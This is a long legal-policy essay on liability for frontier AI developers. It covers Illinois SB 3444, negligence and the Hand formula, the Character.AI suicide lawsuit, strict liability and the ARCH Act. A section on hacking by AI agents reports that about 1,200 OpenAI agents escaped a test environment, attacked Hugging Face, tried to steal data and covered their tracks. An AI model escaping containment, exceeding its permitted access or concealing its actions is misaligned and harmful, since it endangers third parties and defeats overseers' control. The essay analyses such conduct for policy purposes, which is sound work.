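This answer works for some of the words, even "substantial likelihood", which has a history in court. In 2004 the appeals judges of the Yugoslav tribunal held that a commander is responsible for ordering a crime if the commander knew of a substantial likelihood that someone would commit it in carrying out the order. The answer is weaker for the balancing test. Military advantage is hard to measure, but it is one kind of benefit, assessed for one attack. Social and economic benefits could include almost anything, and borrowing the words "clearly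 excessive" gives a judge no method for adding them up. The vagueness objection therefore succeeds mainly against the word "wanton", and much less against punishing someone who knew that disaster was likely.

### The Illinois liability shield

In February 2026, state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in the Illinois General Assembly. The bill would apply the guilty-mind requirement to AI developers for every kind of liability. A frontier developer would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them "intentionally or recklessly". Critical harms are at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, caused through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model that acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a human.

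To earn this protection, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model, then publish a transparency report at release. The protocol would summarise how the developer tests for reasonably foreseeable critical harms, what it does to prevent them, and how it decides that a model has become too risky. The bill sets no minimum standard for any of these, and it lets the developer redact trade secrets. It also treats compliance with another state's similar framework as sufficient, so a developer that already publishes such documents in California might have little left to do.

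OpenAI supported the bill, saying that this approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology, and that it hoped state laws would shape a national framework (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). These reasons support safety rules that do not block releases, but they do not explain why an injured person should have to prove recklessness. A better argument for the shield is that one catastrophe could produce claims larger than any company can pay, and that a developer facing such claims for an honest mistake might withhold a model that would do far more good than harm. In exchange for protection, the developer would publish its protocol, giving the public information it might not otherwise get.

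Critics thought the bill required far too little of developers in exchange for protection from liability. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill sets the bar "very low" and that intent or recklessness is not a common standard for highly dangerous activities, where liability typically does not depend on fault. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, called the bill "pretty indefensible". Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, so his view was already settled, but the text of SB 3444 supports much of the criticism.

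Lior also stressed, correctly, how hard it would be to prove that a company had done something intentionally with AI. But SB 3444 would leave reckless companies liable too, and recklessness is easier to prove. The bill does not define recklessness, but Illinois criminal law defines it as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from reasonable care. The company imagined earlier, which released its model after its own tests had revealed the danger to hospital networks, could well be reckless under that definition.

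Its rival, which ran no such test, is in a better position. It did not consciously disregard a risk it had never identified, and it could have fully complied with an undemanding safety protocol. Additional Protocol I bases a prohibition on foreseeable harm, while SB 3444 mostly bases a reporting duty on it. The Illinois bill also waives its publication requirements if a developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" between the new model's capabilities or risks and those of one it has already evaluated.

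The bill also favours developers by requiring only that a company followed its protocol "prior to the release". A company that promised to monitor its model for dangerous use after release, then neglected to do so, would keep the shield unless its neglect amounted to recklessness.

SB 3444's oddest feature is that carelessness is no longer enough for liability once the damage passes a threshold. Below that threshold, the bill leaves existing law alone, and a careless developer can owe compensation under ordinary negligence. If a model acting on its own criminally injures 90 people because its developer was careless, they may be able to recover their losses, but if it injures 110, they may not. Very large damage therefore removes a remedy under SB 3444, whereas very large expected damage brings an additional ban into force under the Protocol. Concern about ruinous claims can explain the bill's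 approach, but it is hard to defend to the people who lose their remedy.

SB 3444 never reached a vote of the full Senate. The chamber extended the committee deadline several times. The last action in the official record came on 22 May 2026, when the bill went back to the Assignments committee, which decides where bills go next (Illinois General Assembly, *AI Model Safety*, 2026). In July, Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, the state's transparency law (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

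### Hacking by AI agents

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, did things that would normally have led to criminal charges. In the best-known case, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, attacked the AI company Hugging Face, tried to steal data and covered their tracks. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

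It is nevertheless hard to hold the company liable under American hacking law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 requires knowing or intentional access, and prosecutors must show that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, points out that nobody at the AI companies told the agents to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a charge under the present statute. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody might be responsible under current law.

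Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, disagrees. Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it had not known its agents might behave this way, and that after the second, third or fourth nobody could. This conflates two kinds of knowledge. A company can know that its agents sometimes break into other people's systems without knowing that a particular run will do so. The general knowledge does not meet a standard of virtual certainty, but it may well be enough for recklessness, since each published incident makes the risk harder to overlook or justify. A recklessness rule would therefore become stricter in practice as evidence accumulates, provided that prosecutors can show the evidence reached the decision-makers.

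Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the 1986 statute. Hawley's press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, called the bill "announced". Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had already introduced it, but LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* only that they planned to.

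Accounts of the bill also differ on the mental state it requires, and the difference would decide cases. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes liability for AI firms that design recklessly and for users who deploy recklessly. On that description, the bill fits the guilty-mind position. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, gives a more detailed account, in which a developer without reasonable safeguards would be liable if it "knew, or had reason to know" what its system could do. "Had reason to know" is an objective test, so it would reach a company that had never tested its agents but should have realised that they could hack.

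Mills reports that operators, the companies or people who run an agent, would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. In a Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, 葉 (2026) writes that the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause damage. Under Mills's version, it is enough for the operator to know that the agent is running, while 葉's version comes close to the Rome Statute. Both versions also describe the agent as reckless, which is awkward because courts have no settled way to decide whether software consciously takes a risk.

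The two reports agree about developers and probably draw on the same press release, so their detailed accounts are more likely than Roll Call's one-word summary to reflect the senators' plan. If so, the bill would make operators liable only if they had some form of knowledge, but developers liable for negligence. 葉 reports that the liability would be criminal as well as civil, and Murphy said that executives could face prison. The fair notice argument is strongest here, because an executive could go to prison for failing to meet a standard of "reasonable safeguards" that nobody has yet defined for AI agents. Limiting the developers' negligence rule to civil claims would remove most of the objection.

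### Whether fair notice also limits compensation

SB 3444 depends on extending the guilty-mind requirement from punishment to compensation. The Rome Statute gives little support for that step, because Article 25(4) says the Statute's rules on individual criminal responsibility do not affect the responsibility of states. A state that breaks the Protocol's environmental ban can therefore owe compensation under the expectation standard even if no commander had the knowledge needed for a conviction. After the Gulf War of 1990–1991, the United Nations Security Council held Iraq liable for direct environmental damage from its unlawful invasion of Kuwait. Claimants did not have to prove that any particular officer had known what damage the burning oil wells would cause.

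There is a good reason to separate criminal from civil liability. Nobody else has to serve the sentence when a court acquits an executive, but if a court refuses compensation, the people who were hurt bear the loss, and they usually had less notice of the danger than the developer did. Fairness to the defendant is the main concern in a criminal trial, but in a civil claim both sides can appeal to fairness, and the victims of an AI accident will often have the better case.

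A law can also give fair notice without requiring a guilty mind. If a statute required developers to pay for every death their models cause, companies would know exactly when they were liable. A recklessness standard gives less notice, because a company cannot be sure which risks a jury will call unjustifiable. If predictability were the only concern, a developer might do better under strict liability than under SB 3444.

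Companies can fairly complain that existing law is unpredictable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, want to rely on it instead of new safety rules. But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on how careful a developer must be or how to divide responsibility between developer and user. Legislators can remedy this by stating the duty clearly and applying it only to future conduct, without requiring proof of recklessness.

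Ohm drew a similar distinction between punishing a developer and making it pay for the damage. Ohm told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking law against AI companies. Roll Call reports Ohm's view that ordinary civil liability is flexible enough to handle new situations, and LaCasse reports a further proposal for strict liability where an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. Someone can reject strict liability and still accept the distinction.

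The guilty-mind position holds for one kind of civil award, the punitive damages that American courts can add to compensation to punish a defendant. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant must have fair notice of both the conduct that can bring such a penalty and how severe the penalty may be. Reserving punitive damages for intentional or reckless developers would fit that principle and still let injured people recover their actual losses.

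The harder case is an award so large that it destroys the company. Its employees and shareholders may feel punished whatever lawyers call it, and the prospect of such an award may keep useful models off the market. These problems come from the size of the award, and a legislature could address them by capping damages or requiring insurance. A guilty-mind requirement is a cruder solution, because it spares a careless company that could easily pay and still bankrupts a reckless one before some victims have received anything. Under SB 3444, people injured by a merely careless developer would bear the whole loss.

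## The case for ordinary negligence

People injured by a careless AI developer can already sue it for negligence in American courts. Negligence law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that this duty does not depend on a contract or a special statute. A developer owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

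Defenders of negligence can therefore question the need to borrow a foreseeability test from the law of war, since judges were using an objective one long before Additional Protocol I was adopted in 1977. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English landholder built a haystack near a neighbour's cottages, ignored warnings that it could catch fire, and said he would chance it. When the cottages burned down, his lawyers argued that he was not liable if he had honestly used his own best judgment. The court instead held him to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence, because individual judgment varies so much. Under the same standard, an AI company could not defend itself by showing that it had honestly overlooked an obvious danger.

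### The four elements

A claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Foreseeability matters to the first three and does little to help with the fourth.

| Element | What the claimant must prove | The role of foreseeability |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The developer had to take care to protect people like the claimant | Courts usually recognise a duty where conduct creates a foreseeable risk of physical harm |
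| Breach | The developer did less than a reasonably careful developer would have done | A reasonable developer guards against the risks it can foresee |
| Causation | The carelessness led to the injury, and the connection is close enough for the law to count it | Misuse or injury that nobody could foresee usually breaks the connection |
| Damage | The claimant suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates | Courts often refuse to compensate purely financial or emotional loss, even if it was foreseeable |

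Causation is the hardest element of negligence to prove when a stranger misuses a model. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a model without checking how criminals might use it, and a criminal then uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The criminal's decision does not automatically free the developer from liability. Courts now tend to excuse a defendant only if it could not have foreseen the misuse, and AI companies have publicly warned about misuse for years.

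The same writers admit that foreseeability is "somewhat nebulous and pliable". Judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think making the defendant pay would be unfair. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, and states could differ just as widely over AI. Negligence has a much longer record than the Protocol, but a developer cannot predict from that record how a particular court will rule.

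### The Hand formula

The best-known account of breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

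B < P × L

Under the formula, a developer must take a precaution when it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. If the precaution would remove only part of the risk, only that part counts. The relevant probability and harm are those that a reasonable developer could have foreseen at the time. The formula sets no minimum for either, so a cheap precaution can be required even against a remote danger.

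Juries rarely do this arithmetic. California's standard instruction tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is still a good guide to what the lawyers will argue about.

The burden of a precaution includes more than money. If a developer makes its model refuse questions about computer security, for example, the burden includes the help that honest users lose. Sometimes the only adequate precaution is to keep a product off the market. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A company can therefore be negligent in deciding to release a product, as well as in how it carries out the release.

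### Why negligence suits general-purpose models

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026) defends negligence as the main liability rule for AI developers. Most earlier scholars preferred other rules, often with self-driving cars or medical devices in mind. Ramakrishnan argues that their proposals suit those machines better than they suit foundation models, the broadly trained models behind today's chatbots and agents.

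A foundation model can do many jobs and cause harm in many ways. Product liability, the rules for defective goods, normally applies only once a company has sold or distributed something, and it is not settled whether software counts as a product. But a model can do damage while its developer is using it internally, or after a thief has stolen its weights. It can also do damage without being defective, if the developer supplies a dangerous model to an obviously careless customer. A general duty of reasonable care covers all these cases. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, so a rule that required a sale could easily have failed to cover the attack.

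Ramakrishnan's other main argument concerns benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a company is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. A few users may use the answers to harm themselves, while many others need them to take the medicine safely. Because the company receives only a small part of the benefit of answering, it would probably make the model refuse too often if it had to pay for every injury. Under negligence, it pays only if its decision to answer was unreasonable, and a court can take account of everyone the answers helped.

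This matters more for a foundation model than for a narrow one because its uses are more varied. Nobody can identify everyone who will benefit, so the developer cannot charge them all.

Negligence can also discourage useful releases, since juries make mistakes and even a successful defence is expensive. Ramakrishnan answers that judges can dismiss weak claims early by ruling that the developer owed no duty or that no reasonable jury could find a breach. Those rulings give the law its flexibility, but they also let a judge who overestimates the benefits of AI dismiss good claims. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts may strike the wrong balance, but argues that negligence at least lets them look for the right one.

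### A wider duty of care

Ramakrishnan does not defend negligence law exactly as it stands. Suppose an AI sales agent defrauds a customer because its developer never tested it for dishonesty. The customer has lost only money, and courts generally recognise no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on a report that accountants had prepared carelessly for someone else, lost its money, and could not recover it by suing for negligence. A child whom a chatbot draws into sexual conversations faces a similar obstacle, because negligence law compensates emotional injury in only a few situations.

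The obstacle could also affect victims of hacking. If an agent enters a company's database without damaging it, the company may spend a great deal to find out what happened and protect itself. It currently has no claim for that expense under tort law, the part of civil law that includes negligence.

Ramakrishnan would fill these gaps with a new duty. Developers would have to take care not to create and release agents whose actions would be crimes or deliberate civil wrongs, such as fraud, if a person did them. A general duty to prevent emotional distress would be simpler but far too broad. Under such a duty, users who had grown attached to OpenAI's GPT-4o might have been able to sue the company for retiring it.

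The best legal support for the proposal is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court allowed a claim to proceed against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders, because the claimant alleged facts suggesting that the bank knew or should have known of the danger. The loss was purely financial, and a dissenting judge objected on that ground. A developer whose tests show that its model tends to deceive people is in much the same position as the bank, and is more closely connected to the deception because it made the model.

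Ramakrishnan also relies on the promises AI companies have made to governments to guard against such behaviour. This support is weaker because courts usually hold people to a promise for the sake of those who relied on it, and most victims of a fraudulent agent will never have heard of these promises.

### Letting a malfunction reach the jury

Proving breach can be difficult even when the duty is clear. The company holds the evidence, and many of the experts who could explain it to a jury used to work for AI companies, may still own shares in them, or need their permission to study the models. This makes a claim more expensive and lowers the settlement a claimant can expect.

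Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine. If a chatbot actively encourages a teenager to commit suicide, a jury could find the developer careless from that fact alone. The developer could still win by showing what precautions it had taken. In a stronger version of the doctrine, it would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. Courts already do something similar under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that carelessness ordinarily causes.

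The doctrine's reach depends on what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests several possible definitions. A model might malfunction when it does something that would be a serious crime or civil wrong if a human did it, when it violates a clear public expectation of safety, or when it acts against its developer's specific intentions. The last definition would include intentions that a careful developer would have had, so a company could not escape liability by setting no standards for its model.

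These definitions work well for a chatbot that encourages suicide, but less well for misuse. A model that teaches programming to a student who later becomes a thief has worked as intended. If a terrorist gets instructions from a model that its developer trained to refuse such requests, the model has arguably malfunctioned under the last definition, though the developer will reply that no safeguard stops every determined user. In cases like this, which include many of the most feared catastrophes, claimants would probably still need detailed evidence of what the company did wrong.

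### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first prominent test of negligence law against a chatbot company began in Florida in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI app, as well as its founders and Google. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide as a result of long and intimate conversations with the app's chatbots.

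On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed the claims for negligence, wrongful death and product liability to proceed, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). The legal blog AI Laws summarises her test of duty as whether the defendants' conduct created a generalised and foreseeable risk of harm to others. She found that Garcia had alleged enough to meet it. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her order as saying that the defendants, by releasing the app, "created a foreseeable risk of harm". She also treated the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app, not about the ideas its characters expressed.

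Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed because the judge did not consider the alleged conduct outrageous enough. If the law had recognised only that kind of claim, the case would have ended there.

The ruling supports the argument for negligence, but it has limits as a precedent. At that stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Many of them claimed that the defendants actually knew of the risks, so the ruling did not address whether a developer that never looked for the risks would be liable. No jury decided whether the company had taken reasonable care, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case and four related ones.

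Later defendants have mostly contested breach. In a suit over the death of another teenager, Adam Raine, OpenAI replied that it had tested its model thoroughly and built in safeguards. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict. If that pattern continues, courts will spend more time on whether testing was adequate than on whether anyone could have foreseen the danger.

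### Foreseeability in two federal bills

Two proposals in the US Congress would write foreseeability into federal liability law. One, the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in 2025, would make a developer liable for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care in designing an AI system. The claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks.

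A separate duty concerns instructions and warnings. The claimant must prove that the developer knew of the risk or "reasonably should have foreseen" it, given the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when the system left its control. Like the Galić test, this standard is objective and guards against hindsight. It may be somewhat stricter, because it refers to existing knowledge in general rather than the information available to a particular defendant, so a developer could hardly argue that it had not read the published research.

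The bill would also achieve by statute much of what Ramakrishnan wants from the courts. It lets a jury infer a defect from the kind of incident that defects ordinarily cause, and it covers financial loss and emotional distress. Its definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. But its design rules apply to the system as it was at the time of sale or distribution, so they may not cover a model that escapes before release.

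In March 2026, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft of the Trump America AI Act. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes a duty in the draft for developers and deployers of AI systems to prevent foreseeable harm. The draft would also require developers of advanced AI to take part in federal evaluations and would fine those that did not at least $1 million a day.

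Both proposals would allow strict liability claims as well as negligence claims. The AI LEAD Act would allow them for defective and unreasonably dangerous systems even if the developer had taken "all possible care". The sponsors evidently think foreseeability is a workable test for AI but insufficient on its own.

### Weighing benefits or setting a ceiling

Negligence weighs an activity's benefits against its risks, while the Protocol's environmental ban does not. The difference matters most for a model that can both prevent and cause disasters. Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that finds flaws in software. Hospitals would use it to repair their systems, and criminals would use it to break in. Ramakrishnan expects that such releases may often be desirable once powerful hacking models are widespread, because the releases may help defenders more than attackers.

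If a company's release of an AI model would prevent three catastrophic attacks but enable one that would not otherwise happen, a court applying negligence could find the release reasonable. A ceiling copied from the Protocol would not weigh those benefits, so it would forbid the release if the one attack could be expected and was large enough, even though more people would suffer if the company withheld the model.

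Unlike the Protocol's standard, negligence sets no firm limit on expected harm. A large enough benefit could in principle justify a release, however many deaths the developer expects. The developer makes the first estimate of that benefit, and a jury can reject it only after people have died.

Ramakrishnan concentrates on the total harm and benefit to society, partly because these may matter more than fairness between the claimant and the developer when the risks are gigantic. But fairness is also hardest to set aside when the risks are that large, because the people who are killed receive none of the benefits.

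### Why lawsuits are not enough

Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after the fact cannot be the main way of governing the most dangerous AI, whichever rule the courts choose. Fear of lawsuits can discourage companies from investigating risks. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it no reason to worry about harm beyond the value of its assets.

Liability could even make a developer more reckless. A company that has already caused a disaster and expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may rush out another risky model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

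Character.AI shows how quickly an AI company's ability to pay can shrink. In March 2023 it was worth more than $1 billion (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy protection with debts of more than $50 million, which the company attributed to high development costs (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). Its chief executive also mentioned legal and regulatory difficulties (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026), so the lawsuits may have contributed. Anyone who won a large judgment against the company now would have to compete with its other creditors.

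Legislatures could strengthen the incentives. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against a developer that wrongfully injures someone and then fails to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. Directors could also be personally liable for a catastrophe if their company hired no independent evaluators, or left out a safety measure that a comparable developer used and that could plausibly have prevented the harm.

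Ramakrishnan doubts that even these changes would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks and to empower independent bodies to check their work before anyone is hurt. In September 2024, Ramakrishnan wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. Ramakrishnan abandons that view in the 2026 article, arguing that these capabilities are now emerging.

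## The case for strict liability

Strict liability would make a frontier developer compensate the victims of a catastrophe even if nobody could have foreseen it. Those victims would receive nothing under ordinary negligence law or an expectation standard.

The main argument for strict liability is fairness. Without strict liability, the loss falls on the injured, who usually had no say in the decision to build the model and could not have protected themselves. The developer chose to take the risk and hoped to profit from it. American law already applies this reasoning to a few activities, such as blasting rock and keeping wild animals.

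### Abnormally dangerous activities

The American Law Institute publishes Restatements, summaries of case law that many courts follow. Its 1938 *Restatement of Torts* imposed liability without fault for "ultra-hazardous" activities, and explosives were the standard example. In a 1978 decision available on Justia, the Alaska Supreme Court quoted the rationale that no amount of care can make it reasonably certain that stored explosives will not explode. Thieves had blown up the storage site in that case, and the companies responsible for it still had to pay for the damage.

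Lewis & Clark Law School's student handout *Strict Liability* reproduces the current test for abnormally dangerous activities, from section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is "not one of common usage". The handout gives the example of a farmer who burns the straw left on some 50 acres. Such fires escape about 10% of the time despite every sensible precaution, and are then likely to do substantial damage next door. The burning seems to meet the first condition, and whether it meets the second depends on how common such fires are.

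Section 20 still requires foreseeability, as the word "foreseeable" indicates, but applies it to the activity as a whole. The farmer's neighbour must show that people could foresee the danger of burning fields, but not that this farmer could foresee a change in the wind. Similarly, a claimant would have to show that training or releasing frontier models foreseeably carries a highly significant risk, but not that the developer could have expected this model to fail in this way. An expectation standard, by contrast, would require the court to consider the particular release.

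Courts also limit the kinds of harm that strict liability covers. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened the mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their kittens. Washington's Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because that was not the danger that makes blasting abnormally dangerous. If a court classified frontier AI as abnormally dangerous because of the risk of biological weapons, a developer whose model brought down a power grid could similarly argue that strict liability did not cover the outage.

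Gabriel Weil, who criticised Illinois's SB 3444, thinks that training the largest models meets both conditions. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) argues that the activity is uncommon because it requires enormous computing power, and that a large risk remains even with reasonable care because nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe. Replying to a critic online, Weil called the size and foreseeability of the risk the key issue.

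The common-usage condition may be a bigger obstacle than Weil allows. In *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, Simons (2009) reports that the drafters counted electric wires and gas mains as common even where a single company runs them, because they reach most homes. Chatbots also reach many homes, so they might count as common too. Simons found that courts had classed very few activities as abnormally dangerous, and in some states only blasting. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous models will become less unusual as more companies learn to build them, and that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who merely sell dangerous things.

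Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, would abolish the condition that an activity be uncommon. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) calls it a serious mistake of policy because it exempts every common activity, however dangerous. The argument is persuasive because a dangerous product does not become safer when more companies sell it. But judges who follow the Restatement have to apply the condition, and it gives them good grounds to reject a claim against an AI developer. Strict liability for AI therefore probably needs a statute.

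### Paying for risks worth taking

Simons finds that the Restatement justifies strict liability mainly by fairness. Drivers endanger one another about equally, so each can accept a rule under which they pay only for carelessness. A company that blasts rock, for its own gain, endangers neighbours who pose no comparable danger to it. The same reasoning limits who can rely on strict liability. If an animal escapes from a zoo and injures someone who lives nearby, the zoo is strictly liable, but a visitor who came to see the animals has to prove negligence.

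For AI, this would distinguish a user who follows a chatbot's bad advice from a stranger who dies in an attack that the chatbot made possible. The stranger has the better case for strict liability. Most victims of a catastrophe would be strangers in this sense, even if they used chatbots for other things.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that negligence law mostly requires developers to adopt safety practices that already exist. A developer that must pay for every catastrophe its systems cause also has a reason to invent better ones. This incentive matters a great deal while nobody knows how to make very capable systems safe.

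Weil goes further in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, arguing that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent" and that negligence law cannot reach them because no court could name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that the release itself may be the careless act, as *Lance v. Wyeth* established for drugs in Pennsylvania.

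Ramakrishnan is right about releases that were too dangerous to justify. But suppose a model's expected benefits far exceeded its risks, and an unlikely disaster happened anyway. The developer was not negligent, so it owes nothing under negligence law, however well courts apply it. The main disagreement is over who should pay for the harm when the risk was worth taking.

Ramakrishnan would often leave that cost with the victims, so that developers do not hold back answers that mostly benefit other people. Weil answers that governments can reward the benefits directly with grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work. Suppose a user asks for code that is probably harmless but could help an attacker. Even a heavily subsidised developer would have a reason to make its model refuse, since refusing removes the risk of a lawsuit without reducing the subsidy. Only a payment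 for that kind of answer would change the decision, and such a scheme would be very hard to run.

This is a good argument against strict liability for everything a model does, but it is much weaker against strict liability for catastrophes, because most everyday answers carry almost no risk of one. Tools that help both attackers and defenders remain a hard case. Even there, strict liability lets the company release the tool and pay for any catastrophe it causes, an option the Protocol's ceiling would not give it.

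### The ARCH Act

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) is limited to catastrophes in this way. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published it in July 2026 as a model bill for state legislatures.

The bill declares the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity, so courts would not have to decide whether it satisfied section 20. Claimants would have to prove only that a frontier model caused catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage. A developer could not defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Under an expectation standard, a developer would win if it could reasonably say the failure was a surprise.

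The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a short summary of the bill, defends the rule partly by arguing that the company holds the evidence victims would need to prove fault. The institute also objects to contracts that pass liability from developers to smaller businesses. The bill would void any contract that made someone else cover a frontier developer's liability under the bill. It would also exempt independent deployers and users, although they could still be liable under other laws.

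Several developers may have contributed to the same model. A frontier developer might train the original, another developer might retrain it to write better code, and a third might publish the result. Each would be liable for the whole loss, so victims could claim full compensation from the richest. That company could then recover a share from the others in proportion to their contributions to the harm.

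The ARCH Act would add a remedy for victims once the damage became large enough. Below that threshold, they would have to rely on existing law. Illinois's SB 3444, by contrast, would take away a remedy once the damage became large enough.

Under a separate rule in the bill, developers that publish a model's weights would be liable for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from the model, or from anyone's modified version of it, for five years after release. This is an objective test much like the expectation standard, which the bill otherwise removes. The bill does not specify whether a court should judge foreseeability at the date of release or at the date of the harm. A claimant could argue that the general rule, which covers "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model", applies to published models too, but a court would probably follow the specific clause.

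There is a case for the exception, because a developer that has published a model's weights can no longer monitor the model, and others may turn it into something quite different. But this loss of control also makes publication the riskier choice, and the bill would give companies that chose it a defence unavailable to more cautious competitors.

Problems of proof could make this worse. Ramakrishnan points out that a company running a model on its own servers can keep records of its use, which may help victims prove that an attacker used it. A company that publishes the weights has no such records. A court applying negligence law can partly correct for this by finding the decision to publish careless, but strict liability does not depend on how the company behaved. A developer could therefore reduce its exposure under the ARCH Act by publishing its model, though perhaps not by much, since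 AI companies have warned about misuse for years and could hardly call it unforeseeable.

### When the developer cannot pay

The ARCH Act does not require developers to carry insurance. This is a serious omission, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. In Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt its developer.

Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with a developer that has $5 billion in assets, faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of harm, and can choose between three sets of safety measures. The last three columns of the table show the cost of the measures plus the expected loss, which is the remaining risk multiplied by the amount at stake.

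| Safety measures | Cost | Remaining risk | Total with $5 billion at stake | Total with $50 billion at stake | Total with $200 billion at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $510 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $300 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $250 million | $400 million |

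The comprehensive measures are clearly best for society, which bears the full $200 billion, but a strictly liable developer that can lose only its own $5 billion does best with the basic ones.

Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence law gives better incentives here, because a developer that takes enough care can avoid all liability. The figures only partly support this. A developer with basic measures has an expected loss of $50 million, so that is the most it can save by becoming more careful. It would gain by spending another $40 million on the advanced measures if a court accepted them as reasonable, but not by spending another $190 million on the comprehensive ones.

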